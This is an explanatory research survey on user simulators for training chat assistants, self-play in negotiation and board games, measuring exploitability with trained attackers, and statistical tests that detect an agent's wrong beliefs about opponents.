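Every step builds in assumptions about people. The goal is fixed before the conversation starts, so the simulated user has a definite, consistent aim. Because the whole goal is in its prompt, it tends to state everything at once and is unusually clear. The rule for ending the conversation determines how patient it seems. Most simulators are also chat models trained to be helpful, so they cooperate even when playing an annoyed customer. The judges add an assumption about what users value.

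For example, suppose some opening requests lack an important detail, and the assistant can't tell which ones. Answering at once earns 10 points if the request is complete and 2 if it isn't, while asking a question first earns 8 either way. Answering at once is better only if more than 75 percent of requests are complete. If simulated users give every detail 95 percent of the time, answering at once averages 9.6 points, so the assistant learns not to ask. If only 40 percent of real users' requests are complete, the same policy averages 5.2 after release.

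Some developers simulate more than the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Simia, a system in which one language model plays the user, the agent and the software they are using. Simia produced more than 90,000 artificial steps from a few real examples.

### How simulated users differ from people

A simulator can leave out things people do, or do things people rarely do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for 24 simulators. Each simulator pursued goals taken from real coding and writing conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model then described behaviors such as how each real or simulated user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these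 descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often those of real and simulated users fell into each.

The study measured the distance between groups' behaviour, with 0 meaning identical. Two groups of real users were 0.028 apart in coding and 0.020 in writing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, was 0.246 from real users in coding and 0.466 in writing. Simulators made requests and gave background fairly realistically, but differed more from real users in style and in the purpose of individual messages, such as informing or confirming. Most simulators also behaved like one another, so a developer who uses several may add little variety. Combining pairs that behaved differently from each other brought them closer to real users.

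Omitting a real user behaviour from the simulation usually harms the assistant's prior more than adding an unrealistic one. If no simulated user ever changes their mind, the assistant gets no practice with users who do. An invented type of user mostly wastes training time, unless it is common.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with human participants on customer service tasks. They used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, and replaced its simulated customer with 451 people. Three participants played the customer in each of the 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks.

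Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each combines several measurements, such as the share of polite messages. If a measurement is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

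For example, 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps between the agent's success with the simulator and with people, weighting each level by its share of the tasks:

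$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{people}}(b)\right|.$$

The sixth compares ratings of the agent. If MAE is the average difference between the simulator's ratings and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1, the index is

$$\text{USI}=\frac{1}{6}\Big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})\Big),$$

where *D*<sub>1</sub> to *D*<sub>4</sub> are the behaviour scores. The first row below compares groups of participants with one another, which shows how high a realistic simulator could expect to score.

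| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reaction | Agent's success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

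DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all the simulators, and its largest shortfall was in style. Simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite than people. They also gave more details at once, such as a full name, email address and order number where a person might give only a first name. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 percent of messages, twice as often as people did, and changed its approach in 19.1 percent, more than twice as often. People were more likely to blame the agent.

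The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent. It did worse with the four models trained specially to imitate people or play characters. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success to those models' difficulty following long instructions, not to greater realism.

Two of those four, UserLM-8B and HumanLM-opinion, were among the most realistic simulators in the tests by Mehri and colleagues. In coding, HumanLM-opinion was as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro was. (UserLM-8B had an advantage there, since its training data overlapped with the test conversations.) So a simulator may be realistic in one kind of conversation and a poor stand-in for people in another.

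Another limitation is that the index compares simulators and people only as groups, so a simulator in which every customer is occasionally polite can score as well as one with some very polite customers and some rude ones. An assistant trained with the first simulator would have no reason to learn to tell polite customers from rude ones. The participants were also paid to act out a scenario, and customers who have really missed a flight may be harder to deal with.

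Changing the prompt did not easily fix the simulators. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions based on their findings, some behaviours became more humanlike, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The reward can be as unrealistic as the simulated user. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than participants did, and more worth using again. The benchmark's reward, which is based on whether the database ends up in the expected state, also often differed from participants' judgments. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Some of these were probably valid solutions that the check did not cover, but participants may also have missed mistakes in the database.

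### Misjudging an agent and mistraining it

The τ-bench results show that simulators misjudge a finished agent. They don't show that training with those simulators would make an agent worse, because the two uses depend on different quantities. In evaluation, the error is

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{people}}(\pi)$$

for one policy π. Training depends on comparisons between policies, so it goes wrong when a change from π to π′ raises *J*<sub>sim</sub> but not *J*<sub>people</sub>.

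A simulator that added 14 points to every agent's success rate would preserve the differences between agents, so training with it would still work. But a simulator that gave exactly the right success rate for today's agent could still train it not to ask questions. To find out what behavior a simulator produces, researchers have to train an assistant with it and test that assistant with people.

### Four simulators, and a test with people

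Suh and colleagues did this with four simulators, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first was the model prompted to play a user, which is the most common method. The second started with a real person's opening message and let the model write the rest. The third gave the model a random personality, such as an impatient one. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on users' messages from WildChat. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator, keeping the starting model, judges and algorithm the same.

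Before the test with people, they ran two automatic tests. The first was WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real WildChat users, which checks each reply against a list of requirements. The second paired every assistant with every simulator, and the judges scored the conversations out of 100. The last column below shows scores with a simulator that none of the assistants had trained with. That simulator was trained on later conversations with different chatbots.

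| Assistant trained with | WildBench requirements met | Score with prompted user | Score with fine-tuned user | Score with new fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Prompted user | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Prompted user, real opening | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Prompted user, random personality | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

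The first and last of the four trained assistants score almost the same with the prompted user, but almost ten points apart with the fine-tuned users. A developer who tested only with the prompted user would see no reason to prefer one over the other. The gap between assistants also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned user got longer.

In the study with people, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. They saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from it, for at least five turns. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, for a total of at least 450 choices per pair.

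| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompted user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The more realistic simulator produced a better assistant, but the effect was modest, since people still preferred the other assistant in about two choices out of five. Training with the prompted user raised the score with that user by 20 points but had no measurable benefit or harm for people.

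Suh and colleagues tested only the two ends of the range with people. The evidence that a real opening message or a random personality helps comes from WildBench, whose requests come from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuned simulator's training data. They also trained only one assistant per simulator for each starting model, so the intervals don't include any variation between training runs.

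A larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful but not the prompted one. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the WildBench requirements. Assistants trained with the prompted simulator with random personalities met 57.7 percent. They met 57.5 percent when that simulator used a newer model and 59.2 percent when it used a larger one, and neither change was significant. A stronger chat model writes more fluently, but that does not necessarily make its messages more like those of real users.

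On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic prompted one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. That makes sense if the assistants had learned about users rather than the subject, because whether a calculation is right doesn't depend on who asked for it.

### When a less realistic simulator is enough

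Realism helped much less in a later experiment. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several 4-billion-parameter simulators. Their new simulator, fine-tuned on WildChat, privately rates the assistant before writing its next message. It predicted real users' messages far better than a prompted simulator did. Before training, the assistant met 28.8 percent of the WildBench requirements. After training with rewards from an external judge, it met 39.8 percent with the prompted simulator, 40.6 percent with an ordinary fine-tuned one and 41.1 percent with the new one. When the new simulator's own ratings served as the reward, the assistant met 41.4 percent and training took less than half the compute.

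Almost all of the improvement therefore came from training with a simulator, regardless of which one. Two differences from the earlier study may explain this. All the simulated conversations began with a real person's message, which closed some of the gap in Suh and colleagues' experiments. The simulators were also small, and Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuned simulators become more useful as they get larger. Naous and colleagues did not test their assistants with people, so there may also be a difference that the benchmark misses.

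Training with a prompted simulator can clearly improve how a model performs with people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before it writes a description for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and gave the assistant a short request based on the rest. The simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

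With simulated users who answered every question, the share of details recovered rose from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. The researchers then asked 76 people to recreate photographs over 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions increased the image's similarity to the photograph about twice as much as the untrained assistant's did (0.0160 compared with 0.0085, on a scale where 1 means identical). People also answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, 2.8 per round instead of 4.9, and finished sooner.

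Part of the reason may be that this simulated user only had to answer factual questions about a picture, so it had little to get wrong. The reward also depended on recovered details instead of a judge's general impression. The baseline was an untrained assistant, so a more realistic simulator might have produced an even better assistant.

M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with impatient simulated users. If the assistant could ask at most *B* questions, the probability that a user would answer no more than *b* was (*b*/*B*)<sup>1.5</sup>. With a limit of ten, about 35 percent of these users would answer no more than five. This training did not help even when the assistant was tested with impatient simulated users. It recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for the assistant trained with patient users.

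The formula may have been the wrong model of impatience. In the formula, patience does not depend on how the conversation is going, but people stopped earlier with the better assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, a short conversation can be a sign of success, and an assistant trained with the formula cannot learn this.

### Negotiating with a copy

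Self-play doesn't need a separate simulator. Austen Liao, Nicholas Tomlin and Dan Klein tested it on a negotiation game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for them. They exchange messages and then privately submit their claims. If the claims are compatible, each player gets the items they claimed, worth up to 10 points. Otherwise, both get nothing.

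If *X* and *Y* are the values of the items that the two players receive, the first player's reward is

$$R_1=X+\lambda Y,$$

and the second player's is the same with *X* and *Y* exchanged. The game is cooperative when λ is 1, strictly competitive when it is −1, and partly competitive when it is 0. In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated this up to ten times. Sixty people also played against the models, producing 1,175 dialogues.

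| Game | With a copy, before | With a copy, best | With people, before | With people, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Scores with a copy rose by a factor of 14 to 17, and scores with people rose by a factor of 2.5 to 6. These factors are large because the untrained model could hardly play. Copies of it reached a valid agreement in only 6.8 percent of games. In the partly competitive game, this rose to 96.4 percent, also a factor of 14, so the average value of an agreement hardly changed. With people, the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 13.3 to 76.5 percent, again by about the same factor as the score.

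Correlations in the data support this. Among games with people that ended in agreement, scores in the partly competitive game did not rise with further training. The model had mostly learned to follow the rules, keep track of the items and stand by what it had said, which are skills that work with any partner. When the model played with a copy of itself, the value of agreements appeared to improve somewhat over training, but that improvement did not carry over to people.

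The models also show signs of habits that suit a copy better than a person. Dialogues in the cooperative game grew longer, since sharing every detail helps both players. A copy reads every message in full, but people sometimes didn't finish long ones and then submitted claims that didn't fit. Agreement was 91 percent with copies and 64 percent with people.

In the strictly competitive game, the model learned to reach agreements with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4, and in early tests it routinely failed to agree with people. Self-play has its best guarantees in zero-sum games, but those are for methods that compute best responses, and this method imitates above-average dialogues. The game also gives a player little reason to talk. A failed deal is worth zero to both sides, so a player should refuse any deal that favours the other.

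### Copies or expert opponents

Later experiments compared self-play with other training opponents in board and card games. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six competitive games, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice. Each version of the model trained against a random player, a copy of itself, or a search program at one of six strengths. They then tested each version against a random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

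The agent trained against a copy had the highest average win rate, even though some other agents had trained against one of the test opponents. It won 54.76 percent of its games against GPT-4, counting draws as half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the mix of moves in the training data. Before training, the model won only 5.4 percent of its games against the strongest search program, so those games contained few good moves to learn from. Games against a copy contained roughly equal numbers of good and bad moves, and the moves were more varied. Repeating the scarce examples did not make up for the lack of variety, and it lowered the win rate.

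*MARSHAL* tested a 4-billion-parameter model after training it on one game, either by self-play or against a fixed expert. The scores below are normalised, and paired scores are for moving first and moving second, in that order.

| Training game and opponent | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Leduc poker | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, copy | 75.3 / 32.1 | 74.2 / 3.4 | 30.7 / 14.9 | 58.4 / 27.7 | 29.8 |
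| Tic-tac-toe, expert | 88.0 / 42.0 | 63.2 / 28.8 | 20.4 / 5.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 | 12.2 |
| Kuhn poker, copy | 69.9 / 25.5 | 79.0 / 22.5 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 29.4 |
| Kuhn poker, expert | 0 / 0 | 76.2 / 15.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

The expert-trained tic-tac-toe agent was better at tic-tac-toe but worse at most other games. The tests in competitive games used strong fixed opponents, so the agent may also have benefited from facing a familiar kind of player. The expert-trained poker agent scored zero in every other game, which the researchers call overfitting. Exact zeros suggest a more drastic failure than a wrong belief about opponents. The model may have become unable to make legal moves in other games, in which case the result is better evidence of forgetting than of which opponents are good to train against.

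### Why self-play helps in some studies and hurts in others

Differences in the test opponents explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the Hanabi experiments, where agents trained by self-play lost almost all their points with strangers. MARSHAL measured transfer to new games, not to new partners, and its Hanabi scores come from agents playing with copies of themselves, so they can't be used to detect private conventions. The ranking of training methods can also depend on the test opponents, as it did for Alpha-Kitten. The negotiation experiment is stronger evidence because it included people, but the model mostly learned how to complete a game.

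A wrong belief about the other side does less harm in Connect Four than in a negotiation or a writing task.

Language models have a further advantage over agents that start from random play. Because they learned from human text, they already share a language with people and have less need to invent signals. Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play between such models might resemble training with a whole population, because the models have learned from many different writers and can imitate them. This is plausible for the language itself, but evidence from simulated users suggests that it doesn't hold for behaviour, because chat models that play users are far more alike than people are. Training them to be helpful assistants may be part of the cause. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a model without that training behaved more like real users in writing tasks than the finished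 chat model did.

The effect of starting from human data also doesn't last indefinitely, as the language drift of early negotiation agents showed. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that ten rounds of fine-tuning may be too few for it to wear off. In another part of their experiment, they fine-tuned the model on games played by GPT-4 before continuing with self-play in the partly competitive game. Between the second and third rounds, its score with a copy of itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. The drop was much smaller in two similar runs, so chance may account for part of it. Still, a developer who watched only the self-play score would have had no reason to stop after the second round.

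## Detecting wrong beliefs about opponents

Self-play scores may not show that an agent has become worse at playing with people, so developers need other tests. Some tests use stronger or more unusual opponents, and others compare the agent's expectations of its opponents with what they do.

### Scores against one's own pool

An agent that trains against its latest copy wins about half its games no matter how good it becomes, so developers often measure progress against a fixed set of old checkpoints. Ding (2026) did this in *ShuttleArena* with a simulated badminton player that chooses where to intercept the shuttlecock, how to hit it and where to stand afterwards. Ding took a checkpoint every 200,000 training steps, up to 6 million, and used these 30 versions as opponents in a matrix of win rates, with 200 rallies per cell.

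Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but in parts of the matrix the earlier version won. An agent can improve against the current pool while getting worse against an older style. Some of the irregularity is noise, since a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points after 200 rallies.

A single rating for each version would hide such patterns. Ding also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives version *i* a rating ρ<sub>i</sub> and predicts that it beats version *j* with probability

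$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{e^{\rho_i}+e^{\rho_j}}.$$

If three versions always beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, they all get the same rating, so the ratings predict even matches where one side always wins. Ratings are still useful for broad comparisons. Over five training runs, agents that trained mainly against recent checkpoints stopped improving at about 3 million steps, while agents that then switched to a wider range of old checkpoints kept improving until 5 or 6 million.

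All the opponents in the matrix came from one training run, so the matrix can show that an agent has forgotten how to beat its earlier versions, but not how it would do against outside opponents. When Ding compared the agents' rallies with 4,055 professional ones, the agents' rallies were shorter and their shots landed closer to the sidelines. Win rates between checkpoints could not have shown either difference. Such win rates can also rank agents wrongly. In Ananda Kumar's work, the recipe that did best against outside opponents came near the bottom in games among the trained agents.

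### From new seeds to new people

Cross-play between training runs is the cheapest test with strangers, because the developer only has to change the random seed. But two companies that implement the same published algorithm will also make different choices about the network and the training. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether those choices matter. With *K* implementations and *S* seeds for each, they define cross-implementation cross-play as

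$$\text{XIXP}=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k\neq m}\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i,j}\text{XP}(k_i,m_j),$$

where XP(*k<sub>i</sub>*, *m<sub>j</sub>*) is the average score when seed *i* of implementation *k* plays with seed *j* of implementation *m*.

They applied this to other-play in the card game Yokai. They made 22 implementations by changing the type of network, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and other details, and trained each with eight seeds. After dropping the 11 that scored below 5 in self-play, they found an average score of 4.89 when pairing seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 when pairing different implementations. The stricter test changed the result by less than the margin of error. They tested only one algorithm, so the stricter test could not have changed a ranking.

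This result supports using the less demanding test, but the evidence is limited. One team wrote all the variants, and independent developers might interpret an ambiguous description of the algorithm in ways that changing the learning rate would not reproduce. The 95 percent interval for the first average also runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so the comparison could have missed a small gap.

Results in Hanabi give more reason for caution. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, a six-level version of off-belief learning, built on a different learning algorithm, did slightly better than the four-level version in cross-play between seeds. But with bots trained on human games, it scored 14.92, almost five points less. Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play scores between seeds necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

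Developers can also keep some opponents out of training and use them only for testing. This test reveals more if they come from a different source than the training opponents. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents meant to adapt to a teammate during play. In familiar layouts, the agents did moderately better with new teammates trained by reinforcement learning than with hand-written ones, and adapted only weakly to either. A developer who tested only with the teammates trained by reinforcement learning would overestimate how well the agents play with new teammates.

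Tests with people are the most direct, but each run needs new participants. *Moving Out* (2025) describes a repeatable substitute. It splits recordings of human players into two groups with no participants in common, trains a model on each group, and pairs the two models. The partner is then an imitation of a person, so it has the same problems as a simulated user.

People also learn from one game to the next, which short tests miss. In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) entered an agent for two-on-two Pokémon battles on a public server, where it won 59 percent of 150 best-of-three matches against human players. Each side secretly picks four of its six Pokémon before a battle, and in Yu's experience the agent's pick is the first thing opponents learn to predict.

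### Training an attacker

An opponent that studies an agent's habits can be much more dangerous than one that meets it once. Exploitability measures the worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, let *u*(π, σ) be the average score of an opponent that plays σ against the agent's fixed policy π, and let *v* be that opponent's score in equilibrium. The agent's exploitability is

$$e(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)-v.$$

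Ordinary matches may reveal little about a policy's exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock breaks even on average against one that plays each move with probability 1/3, although its exploitability is 1 and the other's is 0. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' peculiar flaws but are themselves easy to exploit.

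In small games, linear programming finds the best σ exactly. In large games, developers freeze the agent and train an attacker against it, as in the attack on KataGo. But the trained attacker *A* is only one of the policies over which the maximum runs, so

$$u(\pi,A)-v\;\le\;e(\pi).$$

For example, a policy that plays 40 percent rock, 27 percent paper and 33 percent scissors loses 0.07 points per game to an attacker that always plays paper. An attacker whose training got stuck on rock would win 0.06 points per game, and one stuck on scissors would lose 0.13. A developer who tested the policy against only the scissors attacker would conclude that it has no weakness.

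A successful attack therefore proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because the attacker may have learned badly. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers earned less against later checkpoints of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with earnings falling to about 0.25 units per round. The later checkpoints may have been less exploitable, or their remaining weaknesses may have been harder to find.

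*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers with different learning methods and reports the best result. The other two reached at least 97 percent of that result on two tasks and 94 percent on a third. This agreement makes it less likely that the best result is a large underestimate, but all three attackers could still miss the same weakness.

Low exploitability doesn't show that an agent's beliefs are right. An agent like Ataraxos can wrongly expect everyone to play as it does and still be hard to exploit, but it misses points that it could have won from flawed opponents. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) measures this missed gain separately, as the best possible score against the actual opponent minus the equilibrium score. Outside zero-sum games, the developer must also decide whether to reward the attacker for its own points or for the agent's losses, because the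 two rewards can lead to very different attacks.

### Comparing predictions with moves

If an agent states probabilities for its opponent's next move, a developer can check them directly. Let *q*(*a*) be the predicted probability of move *a* and *p*(*a*) the actual one. The log loss for a move is −log *q*(*a*), the same penalty that belief networks minimise in training. Adding and subtracting log *p*(*a*) splits its average into two parts:

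$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)+\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The first part is the opponent's entropy, the loss that remains even with perfect predictions because the opponent's moves are partly random. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, the excess loss due to the wrong belief, which is zero only if the prediction is exactly right.

Suppose the agent predicts that its opponent yields with probability 0.9, but the opponent yields half the time. The average loss is −0.5 log 0.9 − 0.5 log 0.1 = 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of the opponent's moves is 0.69 nats, so the wrong belief adds 0.51 nats of loss per move.

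The total loss alone can mislead. In training, where opponents yielded 90 percent of the time, the agent's loss was 0.33. If it made the same prediction against an opponent that always yields, its loss would fall to 0.11 even though the prediction would be wrong. An agent that correctly predicted a 50/50 opponent would have a loss of 0.69 but no excess. Since the developer doesn't know the opponent's entropy, it is better to compare the agent's loss with that of a second predictor, fitted to other games played by the same opponents. The average difference between the two losses is the agent's excess minus the second predictor's, so it can only understate the agent's error, much as a trained attacker can only understate exploitability.

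The excess also determines how quickly evidence of the error accumulates. Suppose the developer suspects that the opponent yields half the time and tests this against the agent's prediction of 90%. The likelihood ratio starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, each time the opponent yields and by 0.5/0.1, or 5, each time it refuses. If the suspicion is right, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.51 nats per move. A ratio of 100 to 1 has a logarithm of 4.61 nats, so reaching it takes about nine moves.

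If the agent's prediction is instead right, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, so the ratio does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 percent. The developer can therefore check the ratio after every move and stop as soon as it reaches 100, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 1 percent.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this test to games in which the situation changes from move to move. If the developer raises the alarm when the ratio reaches *b*, the average time to detection is at most

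$$\frac{\log b+C}{\sum_s\mu(s)\,\text{KL}(s)},$$

where *C* is the largest change that one move can make to the logarithm, μ(*s*) is the share of moves made in state *s*, and KL(*s*) is the excess in that state. In the example, *C* is log 5 and the limit is about 12 moves. It exceeds nine because the last move can carry the ratio well past 100. In simulated soccer and chasing games, Gauthier and colleagues found that detection time grew with the inverse square of the deviation, so an opponent that deviates half as much takes about four times as long to detect.

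### Unknown alternatives and unstated beliefs

The nine-move result depends on a large error, an explicit prediction and a correct guess about how the opponent plays. The table shows how many moves it takes to reach odds of 100 to 1 under less favorable conditions, calculated by dividing the evidence required by the average evidence per move.

| Agent's probability of yielding | Opponent's actual rate | What the tester assumes about the opponent | Moves needed |
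|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | The exact rate | 9 |
| 90% | 70% | The exact rate | 30 |
| 90% | 85% | The exact rate | 376 |
| 90% | 50% | One of 20 equally likely rates | Up to 15 |
| Anything above 62.5% | 50% | The exact rate | 143 |

The fourth row uses a method that Gauthier and colleagues recommend when the alternative is unknown. The tester lists possible alternatives and averages their likelihood ratios. If one of 20 alternatives is correct, its ratio has a weight of only one twentieth, so it may have to reach 2,000 before the average reaches 100. If nothing on the list resembles the opponent, the test may never raise an alarm.

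*Test-then-Punish* (2026) avoids the list by using the opponent's past move frequencies as the alternative and updating them each round. This slows detection at the start, when there are few moves to estimate the frequencies from. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) needs no alternative. It checks whether the moves have the predicted frequencies and whether their order looks random. If the prediction is 50/50, an opponent that strictly alternates between yielding and refusing would pass the first check but fail the second.

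The last row concerns an agent that always demands 80 points and states no probabilities. Its behaviour fits any belief above 0.625, so the developer must rule out that whole range, including the values closest to the truth. This takes 16 times as long as ruling out a stated belief of 0.9. If the network also predicts its own score, the developer has a more definite prediction to check. When an agent predicts 72 points per game and gets 40, the prediction is wrong, but the cause may be the agent's own bad play rather than its belief about the opponent.

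### Recognising a stranger during play

An agent could run such tests itself and switch to a cautious policy when its predictions fail. Bayes' rule can't replace these tests, as Albrecht and colleagues explain, because it only compares the types on the agent's list with each other. A type that fits badly can reach a probability close to 1 if the rest fit even worse.

They therefore developed a separate test. The agent repeatedly simulates the moves that its favoured type would have made, scores how well each simulated sequence fits that type, and rejects the type if the real moves score very differently. Against opponents that chose moves using random probabilities and ignored the agent, most versions of the test were right nearly all the time. Against opponents that reacted to the agent, the test often failed to reject a wrong type because the agent's own moves had not led to situations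 in which the type's predictions were wrong. Accuracy improved considerably for some of these opponents when the agent moved at random, which let it explore more of their behaviour.

A player that detects an unfamiliar opponent must also work out how to respond. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, compared methods that explain an opponent as a mixture of known strategies with methods that build a model from scratch. They measured the score lost by responding to the estimated opponent instead of the real one, as a share of the loss from assuming that the opponent moves at random. When a mixture of known strategies could describe the opponent, their mixture method brought this share below 1 percent after as many games as the opponent has distinct decision points (468 in Leduc poker). For opponents that no mixture could describe,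 it did no better than the random assumption. Their method that builds a model from scratch reduced the share to between 2 and 6 percent, but needed 100 times as many games.

Using a detector can shift the distribution of its own inputs. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate how many steps ahead an opponent reasons and then selects a policy to match. Once the classifier chooses the policies, the games differ from those it was trained on. Retraining it on games played with the policies it selected reduces this mismatch, but the policies may still meet unfamiliar situations.

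### Opponents that differ only when it matters

More games do not help if two models of an opponent predict the same behaviour in all of them. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives an example based on the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share *s* of a pot, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In Clifton's model, the responder considers offers below 0.4 unfair and accepts them only if

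$$s>F+I,$$

where *F* is the responder's dislike of unfair treatment and *I* is what it expects to gain later from a reputation for refusing. One model of the responder has *F* = 0.15 and *I* = 0.05, and the other has these values reversed. In both, the responder refuses offers below 0.2 and accepts those above, so no number of observed games can change the proposer's relative belief in the two models.

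Now the proposer and responder play a game that both know will not be repeated. Reputation no longer matters, and the responder accepts any offer above 0.15 under the first model and any offer above 0.05 under the second. Offering just over 0.15 therefore works under either model and leaves the proposer about 0.85, while offering just over 0.05 leaves about 0.95 but works only if the second model is true. A proposer that started with a probability of 0.9 for the second model expects about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from the lower offer, slightly more than from the higher one, so it makes the lower offer. If the first model is true, the responder refuses and both get nothing.

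Nguyen and colleagues prove that two opponent strategies have the same best responses if they are observationally equivalent, meaning that the learner's observations have the same probabilities under both, whatever the learner does. Confusing such strategies is therefore harmless. Confusing Clifton's two models can still cause harm because they are equivalent only in the games that the proposer observed, and the harm comes from a game with different incentives.

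Clifton analyses this extreme case and mentions only briefly that models which are almost indistinguishable also cause trouble, since data are always finite. Two models can be this close if they differ only on rare, high-stakes moves. Suppose they agree about an opponent except in one move out of 1,000, when the opponent faces a serious threat. One model then gives a 90 percent probability of yielding and the other 10 percent. Each such move provides 1.76 nats of evidence on average, but the average over all moves is only 0.00176. Evidence of 100 to 1 therefore takes about 2,600 moves, including two or three serious threats, and by then the agent has already had to make the decisions that depended on knowing which model was right.

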